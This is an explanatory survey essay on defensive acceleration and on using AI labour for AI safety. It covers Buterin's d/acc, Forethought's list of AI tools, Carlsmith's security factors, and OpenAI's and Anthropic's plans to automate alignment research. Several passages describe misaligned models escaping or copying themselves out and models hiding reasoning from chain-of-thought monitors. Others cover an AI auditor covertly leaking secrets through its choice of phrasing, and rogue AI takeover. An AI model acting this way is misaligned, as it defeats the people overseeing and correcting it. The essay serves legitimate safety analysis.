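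Buterin thinks defenders will eventually win in software security, because developers with good bug-finding AI can remove flaws before they release a program. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey by an AI research tool. The trend assumes top-quality security techniques, which few organisations use, and an attacker may need only one bug. To counter persuasion, he proposes that people have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. Politicians, civil servants and programmers could have it first, as their decisions might matter most in a short crisis.

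Buterin accepts that the biological defences depend on conditions outside biology. The hostile AI must not control all the organisations that provide physical security, be able to hack every country's defences at once, or have convinced people that defending themselves is pointless. He therefore partly concedes the objection, because a failure in cyber defence could disable good biological defences.

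Buterin argues more convincingly that defence can work without being complete. An AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if the attack were likely to fail even partly. This lowers the standard that defences must meet, but only against an attacker with something to lose. Incomplete defences offer much less protection against a small group that wants to cause as much harm as it can.

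### Balance of power in the later essays

Much of the 2025 response depends on no one getting too far ahead. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He therefore favours spreading AI capabilities widely and considers hostility to open models risky, though he doesn't want anyone to speed up frontier AI just because they publish it. He still supports alignment work, transparency rules for AI companies, and slowing down superintelligence. His reliance on a balance between actors is hard to reconcile with his 2023 essay, which called a balance among many AI systems unstable. The 2025 response explains why such a balance would be valuable but does little to show that it could last.

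In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), published on 28 November, Buterin used this argument against "Plan C", which Scott Alexander wants to keep possible. Under it, safety-minded AI companies would race to build a lead, pause among themselves just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use the time to make one system safe. They would release it just before their rivals caught up. Despite the plan's careful tone, Buterin considers it the same in practice as an openly nationalist race for dominance, because both depend on the right people winning. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he would instead combine public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

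### Entrepreneur First's programme

The clearest attempt to turn the agenda into companies came from Entrepreneur First, a London firm that funds people while they look for co-founders and ideas. Matt Clifford, who had helped the British government set up its AI Safety Institute, announced a programme for "defensive acceleration" in May 2024. In *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024), he credited Buterin and invited founders to join a small group starting in September. Participants would get twelve weeks of living expenses, and Entrepreneur First could then invest $125,000 for 8% of a company, plus another $125,000 that would convert into shares later.

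Clifford calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" and lists questions instead of ranked projects. He asks, for example, what governments will need against terrorists with much stronger cyber capabilities, and what would help a world with billions of capable AI agents go well. His short name for the idea, "def/acc", drops the reference to decentralisation in "d/acc". Buterin tries to make protection independent of who is in charge, whereas Clifford is happy to equip governments.

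The programme also needs businesses that investors will back. Buterin argues in *d/acc* that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", which is why he puts so much effort into funding public goods. A start-up can sell pandemic sensors or security software, but it would have more trouble making money from a vaccine whose recipe anyone may copy.

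## Forethought's list of AI tools for existential security

Forethought's list, by the researchers Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, covers only uses of AI, so it leaves out Buterin's air filters and masks. They also drop his condition about decentralisation and instead judge a tool by how much it would help humanity through a period in which they consider AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk. Tools that don't directly defend anyone can therefore qualify, such as those that help governments foresee a danger or agree on how to respond.

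### The nine applications

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reason that people facing a new danger have to understand it, agree on a response and then carry it out. They describe a cluster of AI applications for each step, with three examples in each cluster.

The first cluster, which Forethought calls epistemic, is meant to improve people's understanding. AI forecasts of new technologies and their consequences would give people time to prepare, and rivals who trusted the same forecaster would disagree less about what was coming. For "collective epistemics", AI systems would check facts or test how truthful other AI systems are, so that people know which sources to rely on and don't fail to cooperate because they trusted the wrong one. AI for philosophy, the most unusual entry, is meant to prevent moral errors that are catastrophic but hard to notice. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026)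 gives the examples of handing the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious and mistreating digital minds that are.

The tools in the second cluster help parties reach and keep agreements. In automated negotiation, each party would tell an AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates would go through far more proposals than people could before returning with one to approve. In a podcast discussion of the list, Vaintrob pointed out that human negotiators often limit the number of parties and make only a few formal proposals, because each round takes so much time and effort. Treaty verification would help where every side likes a deal but doubts that the others will keep to it. Structured transparency means letting people learn a particular fact without seeing all the information behind it. For instance, an AI monitor might check that nobody is building an extremely destructive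 weapon, without the loss of privacy that surveillance usually involves.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes a neutral AI mediator that hears each side's private information, but accepts that negotiators will sometimes benefit from misleading it. Suppose a seller would accept 40, a buyer would pay 100, and the mediator always proposes the midpoint, 70. If the buyer claims to be willing to pay only 60, the price falls to 50. But if the seller's minimum were 65, the same lie would prevent a deal that both wanted. Forethought hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps, or in which it is hard to tell when it would.

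The third cluster targets specific risks. Vaintrob calls it a bit of a "cop-out", because it includes whatever people already working on a risk could usefully automate. One example is AI safety research, which would have to be automated early enough to keep up with automated research into AI capabilities. Another is information security. If powerful models were harder to steal, fewer groups would have them, which could make it easier to agree not to race. It would also be harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of its developer's computers. The last example is monitoring for pandemic pathogens. Screening could stop someone from synthesising a new virus, and surveillance could catch an outbreak while it was still small.

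### Priorities without an order

Forethought guesses that the most important applications fall into these three clusters, but it doesn't rank them. It accepts that other applications could help indirectly. For example, AI that raised crop yields might prevent a war over food that might have led to something worse. Vaintrob also expects AI for medicine and tutoring to do a lot of good, but leaves them out to concentrate on existential risks. Better prioritisation within the list is among the work Vaintrob most wants from others, especially experts in the relevant fields.

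The paper suggests that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should work on these applications now, and that more than half could reasonably do so once the applications matter more. It argues that many people can build different tools in parallel, whereas people trying to influence policy often compete for the same few opportunities. Vaintrob calls the 30% a "loose number" and estimates that reaching it would take at least five times as many people as were doing this work in early 2025, which implies that their share was then about 6% or less. The paper doesn't rank the applications, so the figure is little help to someone choosing between forecasting and pathogen monitoring.

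### An AI inspector for treaties

Treaty verification shows what these tools would have to do, but the basic idea also applies to ordinary transactions. A journalist can't tell whether a story is worth buying without hearing it, but after hearing it, the journalist no longer needs to buy it. If the journalist and the seller both trusted an AI system, it could assess the story, recommend a price, and then be reset to its state before it received the story.

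Suppose two states agree not to train AI models above a certain size. State A has a data centre that also does secret military work, so it won't let state B's inspectors in. In Vaintrob's version, B supplies an AI system that it trusts, and A gives this system full information about what the data centre is doing. The system reports to B whether A has kept to the agreement. A then checks that the system has been reset, so that B doesn't learn about the military work.

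In Forethought's 2026 sketch of the procedure, the two sides would hire the AI auditor together and agree on its questions in advance. The auditor would review all of A's data and ask for anything important that seemed to be missing. In its report, it would answer the questions, describe how good its access was, and state whether it had encountered attempts to distort its conclusions. Both sides would receive the report, and A's data would then be deleted from the auditor's servers.

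A could still cheat by showing the auditor a convincing fake, because the auditor is software that relies on the data it receives and can't walk around the building as a human inspector could. One of Forethought's suggested first projects is a system meant to detect whether its environment is fake, and Forethought imagines that robots might eventually visit sites and interview staff. A could also have an undeclared second data centre. Inspecting the first site wouldn't reveal it, so the states would need other ways of looking for hidden computers.

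Each side also needs to know that the other hasn't tampered with the auditor. Secure hardware can help, because a hidden key inside a chip can prove that the chip is genuine, as ARIA's *Programme thesis Scaling Trust* explains. But hostile states may not trust the same chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026) tries to avoid this problem with separate systems that control how information moves. Its design taps the data centre's network, repeats and cross-checks computations, and adds physical monitoring.

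The promise that the auditor won't leak may be the hardest to keep. In Vaintrob's version B built the system, so B could have set up a code with it beforehand. If the auditor can phrase the same finding in two ways, its choice can carry the answer to one secret yes-or-no question. Ten such choices can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, enough to pick out one military site from a list of a thousand. Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information leaks need not limit the harm, because the parties can use a tiny channel to pass on the most damaging fact. A fixed form with three possible answers ("compliant", "not compliant" and "unable to tell") would leave much less room for a code. But it would leave B without an explanation if the answer was "not compliant", which is when B would most want one.

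Forethought lists its six coordination technologies roughly in order of how achievable they are with current AI, with confidential verification last. It suggests starting confidential verification with legal, financial and supply-chain audits, where a mistake would be less dangerous. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing in verification now can widen the political options available later, which is a reason to start well before any treaty.

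### Which tasks to automate

Forethought's test for work worth automating is meant for people who already work on an existential risk and want to hand some of their work to AI. It favours tasks that are frequent, feasible and self-contained, with clear inputs and outputs. The software repair described earlier passes this test.

Inspecting a data centre fails this test as a whole, because treaties are rare and the inspector has to follow up whatever looks odd. Some parts of the job pass, such as searching a day's logs for signs of a large training run. That search has a definite input and output, and someone would need to do it every day at every site. Parts of an application are therefore more likely to pass the test than the whole application.

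Pieces like these don't inherently need a general system. A specialised one might search the logs just as well, although deciding which records are missing and what they might have contained seems to need a more general one. Most of Vaintrob's examples of improving a tool involve adapting a general model, such as by training it further on forecasting questions. Vaintrob accepts that the next general model may outperform such a tool, but thinks even a temporary lead is worth having.

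One limitation of the test is that it starts from tasks people already do, whereas Forethought also expects cheap AI labour to make new kinds of work possible. For example, a contact-tracing app could give each user personal advice about infection, and a negotiating tool could explore the reactions of many different coalitions to each possible agreement. This work would take far too many people to do now, so nobody would find it by going through their current tasks.

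The other limitation is that a task can have clear inputs and outputs without being checkable. A system might answer a philosophical question with a tidy essay, and no one might be able to tell whether it was right. *AI for AI for Epistemics* discusses this problem. Forecasts are fairly easy to score once events have happened, and developers could test methods sooner on models trained only on text from before a certain date. With conceptual research, people may reward explanations for being satisfying rather than true, and a system trained on their approval could become persuasive instead of accurate. Forethought expects this to matter more as AI takes over building such tools, because anyone with enough computing power will be able to make them quickly, but it will still be hard to know which to trust.

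### Applications and paradigms

Forethought distinguishes speeding up useful applications from another way to influence AI development, "differential paradigm development", which means helping safer kinds of AI system to succeed. Its main example is favouring scaffolded agents over agents trained end to end. In a scaffolded agent, ordinary software calls a language model repeatedly and passes text from one step to the next, so people can read much of the intermediate work. An agent trained end to end learns the whole task from the results, and its intermediate steps may be much harder to follow.

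The two approaches could apply to the same tool. A funder who pays for a better forecasting system speeds up an application, and if they also insist that the system reason in readable steps, they favour a paradigm too. Buterin's preference for AI tools over autonomous agents is closer to favouring a paradigm, even though he and Forethought both start from defensive acceleration.

Favouring a paradigm could have a larger and more lasting effect, because later developers build on existing foundations. But Forethought says it might not work, because the technology may largely determine which paradigm wins, and competing with the companies behind the dominant one could be very expensive. Success might also speed up AI in general more than a single application would. Forethought therefore thinks it more realistic to give promising early paradigms a fair chance than to keep funding one that would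 already have taken off if it were going to. The line between applications and paradigms isn't sharp, since an application in one generation of AI can become the foundation for the next.

Vaintrob chose to work on applications partly because paradigms were further from Vaintrob's expertise, so the list's focus doesn't imply that applications matter more. Both authors think safer paradigms are promising and might deserve more attention.

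### The dangers of better coordination

In the 2025 list, Forethought warns that the second cluster, tools that help groups coordinate, could help a small clique take power and keep it. It is particularly worried about tools for making binding commitments. If a government could set up an AI system to retaliate automatically, its threats would be more credible, and rivals might race to extort each other. People could also use such tools to commit humanity to permanent choices before anyone understands enough to choose correctly.

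By 2026 Forethought had made these warnings more specific, naming collusion between AI companies, coup plots and crime rings. It considered confidential tools the most open to abuse. The treaty inspector, for example, could also help companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Like the two states, these companies suspect each other of cheating but don't want to share confidential information, and the inspector could confirm compliance without revealing anything else.

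Forethought still expects some of these tools to do more good than harm. Small groups with clear common interests can already organise fairly easily, so making coordination easier could do more for the large groups that they exploit. Tools that work in the open, such as AI systems that help a meeting find common ground, also seem hard to misuse. Forethought adds that somebody will almost certainly build coordination tools anyway, so it is better for careful people to start early.

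The argument that the technology is coming anyway is weakest for confidential verification. Forethought doubts that commercial incentives will be enough to get it adopted and wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for it. Their funding may bring forward a technology that would otherwise have come much later, so they can't use that argument to excuse its misuse. Forethought also says that it isn't yet confident which coordination tools are best and that it has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

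Epistemic tools have a similar problem, which Forethought calls "trust lock-in". People tend to use tools they trust, and wide use tends to make a tool more trusted. A mediocre or biased fact-checker that became popular early could recommend itself over its rivals and be very hard to replace. Forethought proposes making such systems open to audit, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust.

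### Work since March 2025

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt have since turned parts of the list into designs. With Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar, they published *Design sketches for a more sensible world* in February 2026, an overview of 17 technologies in four groups. Three of the groups develop the original clusters on understanding and coordination. They include tools that show a public figure's record of accuracy on a topic, trace a claim back to its source, or give anyone a forecast as easily as a web search. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* suggests that honesty might start to be rewarded if such records were easy to look up. The fourth group, "angels-on-the-shoulder", is mostly new and consists of personal assistants that brief people before decisions or warn them when they are about to do something they might regret.

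None of the four groups covers the risk-targeted cluster, and philosophy has no entry of its own. The authors don't describe these omissions as a change of priorities, and other people were already working on automated safety research and cyber defence. Still, Forethought's own follow-up has focused mainly on helping people reason and cooperate.

Some of the newer designs also have uses that could come sooner than the 2025 list suggested. In structured transparency for democratic oversight, AI systems would compare a public body's statements with its internal records and flag contradictions for people to examine. Forethought's example of the harm caused by poor oversight is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. An existing watchdog could start with records it already has the right to see, but giving AI systems continuous access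 to an institution's data would probably require new laws.

Other organisations have funded related work. The Future of Life Foundation ran a 12-week programme from July to October 2025 for people building AI tools for reasoning and coordination, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* describes the programme as a mix of research fellowship and start-up incubator. The foundation planned for participants to present their prototypes to funders at the end. According to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter, several projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, but it was uncertain whether there would be more fellowships. The Cooperative AI Foundation invites proposals for negotiation and conflict-resolution tools in *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*. ARIA, the British research agency, has funded teams through its *Scaling Trust*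 programme, whose subjects include the secure hardware and cryptography that a confidential inspector would need.

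## Carlsmith's case for using AI labour on AI safety

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* appeared in the same month as Forethought's list, and Carlsmith describes the two perspectives as quite similar. But his essay is about a single danger, that people could lose control of AI systems. This focus makes it easier for him to say which use of AI matters most. It also commits him to the claim that AI can help with alignment before people have made a major breakthrough on it themselves. Some people who share his worry reject that claim.

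### The three security factors

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith sets out a simple model of AI safety. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built so far, and a "safety range", which ends at the most powerful system it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that help it do so: safety progress, which makes more powerful systems safe to build; risk evaluation, which shows, imperfectly, where the dangers are; and capability restraint, which means holding back development until it is safe to continue. He suggests uses of AI for each.

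| Security factor | What it does | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | Extends the safety range | Alignment research, securing software, spotting rogue AI activity, blocking manipulation, countermeasures to particular kinds of attack, ordinary economic competition |
| Risk evaluation | Shows how dangerous a further step would be | Designing and running tests, writing and assessing arguments that a system is safe, creating flawed models to study, forecasting |
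| Capability restraint | Holds the frontier back when necessary | Advising decision-makers, negotiating, making commitments verifiable, monitoring chips, private inspections, enforcing rules, explaining the risks |

One entry in Carlsmith's list covers much of Buterin's biological programme. It includes rapid tests, vaccines and far-ultraviolet light because a rogue AI might attack with a biological weapon. Carlsmith also includes cybersecurity, which makes it harder for a rogue AI to escape or take over other people's computers. He notes that better security could undermine some proposals for keeping rival AI projects in check, because they rely on each side being able to sabotage the other's project by cyberattack.

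Some of the uses under capability restraint are not defensive, such as hacking dangerous projects to shut them down and, in the extreme case, helping armed forces enforce limits on AI. Carlsmith calls the military use one of the "scariest" on his list.

Carlsmith also includes a catch-all factor, "backdrop capacity", for how rich, healthy, wise and well governed a civilisation is. AI could improve all of this, but he thinks the effect on the risk of losing control is too diffuse for safety work to target. Buterin, by contrast, added a "thrive" axis for such benefits.

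### Why safety falls behind without AI labour

Carlsmith's sense of urgency comes from two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which are then better at the same work. In the safety loop, developers use systems that they can already use safely to work on the security factors. This extends the safety range, so developers can safely use more capable systems, which can do more for safety.

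Suppose only the capabilities loop gets AI labour. Developers can run many fast copies of a good AI researcher, so the frontier moves faster, and each advance improves the AI researchers. Safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, so the safety range grows at about its old pace and the frontier eventually passes it. In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith described "zillions of really, really smart AIs" advancing capabilities while safety has to wait for "the slow human".

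An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the frontier is at 8 on a capability scale, the safety range ends at 10, and both rise by one point in the first year. If AI labour then doubles the gain in capabilities every year while safety still gains one point a year, the frontier goes to 9, 11 and 15, and the safety range to 11, 12 and 13. The frontier leaves the range during the third year. If safety gains double on the same schedule, the two-point margin remains. But if they start doubling a year late, the range reaches only 14 in the third year, and the frontier still passes it. Carlsmith lists such a delay among his practical worries, because AI may develop the abilities needed for safety work later than those needed for capabilities research.

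The developer could also wait before building the system at 15. It would have to wait two years if people did all the safety research, or about three months with the AI help that started late. AI labour can therefore reduce the restraint a developer needs, though it doesn't remove the need. Restraint has a drawback for safety too, because a developer that holds back the frontier goes without the better AI researchers that further progress would have produced.

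The argument is weaker if alignment is easy enough for a few people to solve, or if AI progress is slow. Carlsmith thinks either could be true but doesn't want to rely on them. METR's estimate that AI may already be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic makes slow progress look less likely. The argument shows that the consequences could be very bad if AI can't do good safety research, but not that it can.

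### What comes first and what comes last

Carlsmith puts automated alignment research first. He envisions AI systems eventually doing the whole job, from proposing and criticising ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. He ranks it first partly because the other forms of safety progress work by limiting what a rogue AI could do. He doubts that such limits would be enough against a superintelligent system, so he thinks people will at some point have to shape the motivations of AI systems.

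The ranking is based on importance rather than ease. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith expects AI's work on forecasting, cybersecurity or chip monitoring to be easier for people to evaluate than its work on alignment research, especially the parts of alignment research that experiments can't settle.

Carlsmith puts what he calls "eating free energy" near the bottom. If well-behaved AI systems are already competing throughout the economy, a rogue AI will find it harder to gain a lot of money and influence. He accepts this but doubts that it is "the most leveraged place for safety efforts to focus". One likely reason is that companies will use AI in the economy whether or not anyone concerned with safety encourages them. He leaves most of the uses in between unranked.

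A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that the evidence for the ranking doesn't match it. Nearly all of Carlsmith's examples of AI already helping with alignment, such as watching models' reasoning for signs of cheating or blocking harmful requests, limit what models can do. Few of them help to shape models' motives, which he expects to be necessary in the end.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith hopes for a period, which he calls the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve the security factors radically but cannot yet disempower humanity. If governments and companies can manage only a limited pause, he suggests using it then. If they paused earlier, researchers would have less capable AI to help them, and if they paused later, researchers would be working with systems that could already take over. Whether AI systems can disempower humanity depends partly on outside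 defences, so securing software and preparing for pandemics could lengthen the period as well as being useful in themselves.

Different uses may have different sweet spots. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help with coordination before it can do alignment research. That order would be convenient, because AIs could help negotiate a pause and then do alignment research during it. But Carlsmith notes that if the main obstacle to a pause is a lack of political will, AI labour may not help much.

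Carlsmith isn't sure that a sweet spot exists. AI systems might become able to disempower people before they become very useful for safety, or developers might fail to get good safety work from systems capable of it. The period could also be too short to matter. If it spanned an eightfold increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, it would last 21 months at the seven-month doubling time that Buterin cited in 2025, and less than 11 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

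Carlsmith points out that the advice to save a pause for the sweet spot treats restraint as something people can use up, when they might get better at it with practice. An early pause could establish the inspections and alliances that a later one would need. A company that rushes towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment also gives outsiders good reason to doubt that it will.

### Frontier labour, with or without agents

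Carlsmith thinks of AI as labour, so his list of uses is open-ended. It could include any safety work a person might do, because he expects AI to be able to replace people "across the board" in the limit, provided that people can trust it. He thinks the improvement could come from a very large number of small contributions by many people and AI systems, and doesn't expect any single use to save the world.

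Carlsmith's case assumes general systems at the frontier of capability, but not all of them need to be agents. In his essay on automating alignment research, he suggests that AI systems without long-term goals could do some of this work. A field can aim at a distant result while each contributor does a limited task, and an AI that analyses another model's internals may not need to know much about its own situation. Such a system would lack autonomy but could still be general. He also mentions a narrow "scientist AI" that would help develop whole brain emulation, meaning a working copy of a person's brain on a computer. These copies could then do safety research.

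A specialised AI scientist would have one advantage over an automated alignment researcher because, as Carlsmith accepts, alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most science does, including human psychology, game theory and computer security. But today's leading models have already learned about these subjects from the internet, and he considers the added risk of having them do alignment research worth taking. To get the full benefit of an AI that knows nothing about these subjects, developers would have to train it very differently.

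### Whether people must make progress first

The opposing view is that AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith links one version of this view to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that turned to the alignment problem around 2003 and has given priority to policy and public communication since 2023. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, don't think people should attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence either. They would first enhance human intelligence, for instance through brain emulation, and then have the smarter people solve alignment. That could take a long time, so MIRI wants governments to agree on an international halt. By December 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an "extinction-level catastrophe" extremely likely without one.

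Yudkowsky and Soares explain their objection to AI help in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a fairly weak AI could help people understand what happens inside other models. But they argue that this is no more a plan for alignment than knowing what happens inside atoms is a plan for a safe nuclear reactor (quoted in *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review). They write that an AI that could solve the whole problem "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy" (quoted in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*). If they are right, there is no sweet spot for the work that Carlsmith ranks first.

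There is now some evidence that AI can help with more than understanding. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to make a model less deceptive. The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This is evidence against the claim that AI labour is unhelpful, at least where a test can measure the result. It is much weaker evidence that people could trust AI with the parts of alignment research they can't test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone.

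Yudkowsky doubts that success with weaker systems would carry over at all. In a discussion of MIRI's essay *The Problem*, he compares AI to a dragon growing up in a city. What its owner learns while it is young and harmless has to work the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down, even if it takes ten years to grow. A critic replied that a difference between two situations doesn't by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thought Yudkowsky needed to say which differences would make the safety methods fail. Yudkowsky answered that many things would change at once, and that even if researchers foresaw most of the resulting problems, the rest would be enough to cause disaster.

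Carlsmith takes the danger seriously, but thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI help now. He argues that if people could learn to build a safe superintelligence by themselves, they could also build a safe AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, because that is no harder. They could then use it to help with the rest. If people can do neither, he agrees that the world would need enhanced people or would have to do without superintelligence. But he thinks anyone who expects expert-level AI researchers to fail has to explain why enhanced people would succeed. He also doubts that human motives would make enhanced people safe, since ordinary people are safe partly because any one of them can do little alone.

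Carlsmith's preference depends heavily on how hard a long global pause would be. MIRI doesn't claim it would be easy. Its 2024 strategy update called its own policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to work than any other plan it knew of. The two sides therefore disagree about which of two difficult plans has the better chance, and some work serves both. For example, strong evidence from AI researchers that they couldn't solve alignment would strengthen the case for a halt.

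### Capability as a single line

Much of this dispute treats capability as a line, with one point where AI becomes useful for safety and another where it becomes dangerous. One of the essay's readers accepted the line as a simplification but objected to the safety range, meaning the levels of capability a developer can handle safely. The reader argued that the most capable system a company could handle by doing everything right may be far more capable than any it would handle safely in practice, and that everyone's survival depends on all developers staying within their ranges. Another reader wanted a separate axis for alignment, because two equally capable systems pose very different risks if only one has bad aims.

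Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one. In a footnote to the earlier essay, he had called capability "extremely multi-dimensional" and said that the model could allow for this by having developers avoid unsafe regions instead of staying below a line. The sweet spot would then be a region too, and developers could try to reach it by choosing what to make a system good at. The review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book proposes something like this, with AI that is far better than people at predicting which safety strategies will work but has little ability to steer events. The reviewer thinks this is feasible because much of AI's progress in steering has come from deliberate efforts to improve it. Those efforts also produced the agents that companies now sell, so developers would have a commercial reason to keep improving steering as well as prediction.

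## The AI companies' plans to automate alignment research

AI companies had taken up the idea several years before Carlsmith defended it in his essay. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested building a "minimum viable product" for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that people can use. Researchers would build an AI system that does alignment research about as well as people do, align it well enough to make its work usable, and have it help align the next, more capable system. Leike explained the appeal in a 2023 interview, saying that nobody knows how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive today can work it out, but that aligning the next generation of models is much easier.

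Leike expected people to find it easier to judge alignment research than to produce it, which would let them supervise an AI researcher that works faster than they do. He also expected such a researcher to be fairly safe. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it needed only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant subjects, and that language models don't pursue goals of their own by default. OpenAI was imagining a language model with little autonomy, though such a model is still a general system.

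Automation would also make research effort easier to move. A company could switch computing power from automated capabilities research to automated alignment research faster than it could retrain its engineers as alignment researchers, though this helps only if the company makes the switch.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI turned the idea into a project, Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They gave themselves four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI that can do alignment research at about human level, then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

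DailyAI's *OpenAI plans to increase research efforts on “superintelligent” AI* lists three stages in the first half of the plan: developing a scalable training method, validating the resulting model and testing the whole process. To train the model on work that people can't judge unaided, OpenAI wanted other AI systems to help judge it, a form of scalable oversight. It would also study whether good behaviour on tasks that people can supervise carries over to tasks they can't. To validate the model, OpenAI would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the network. Finally, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their methods caught them. This test can show that a method is inadequate, but a method that passes may still miss faults that arise by accident.

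OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. This was a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more. If the total had doubled every year, for example, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of it three years later.

The project lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and people familiar with its work told reporters that OpenAI had never given it the full share of compute it had promised. Superalignment therefore ended before anyone could find out whether its central idea worked, and it is better evidence of how easily a company can give safety work less than it promised. Leike went to Anthropic, where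 his team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive set new goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). These are broader than the company's 2023 goal of an automated *alignment* researcher, because an automated AI researcher could work on alignment or on other subjects.

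On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had its "intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI now aims to have the full automated researcher by March 2028. It would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. The company says that "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

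By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day worked by a member of its research organisation. This measures how long the agents ran, which is a poor guide to how much they achieved, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than one might infer from such figures. The company also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code was the largest part in January and has grown since, as have technical help and the monitoring of training and test runs. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of the output.

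The agents also often need help. In the previous six months, over half of their successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That fits OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction, but reaching the milestone doesn't show that the system can work unsupervised for days. The figures also don't separate alignment research from other work, so they don't measure how much the intern has contributed to it.

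Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, published a much gloomier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), on the same day. He writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share minimum safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

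Much of Pachocki's concern is about monitoring. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. In training, the company rewards the result and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. The reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

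This is a particular problem for the 2028 goal, because people would have to supervise an automated researcher while it works on subjects they understand poorly. Pachocki adds that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from training to new situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI may then have to rely on an AI researcher to produce the theory it needs to judge whether its AI researchers are reliable.

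### Anthropic's use of Claude

Anthropic's reason for automating alignment work is that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In the experiments it has published so far, Claude searches the literature, proposes training methods and data, trains a model and tests the result. For now, Anthropic sees this as a way to find promising methods that people can refine. If Claude becomes better at alignment research than the best human researchers, the company might want it to align its stronger successors directly. This would extend Leike's 2022 proposal to systems well beyond human level.

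Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. It published the figure with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

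The same index was below 1% in February. If the method stayed the same, generous marking alone can't easily explain such a steep rise, but the exact level depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. The 26% also covers all AI research and development, most of which makes models more capable, so Anthropic could raise the figure a lot without automating any alignment research.

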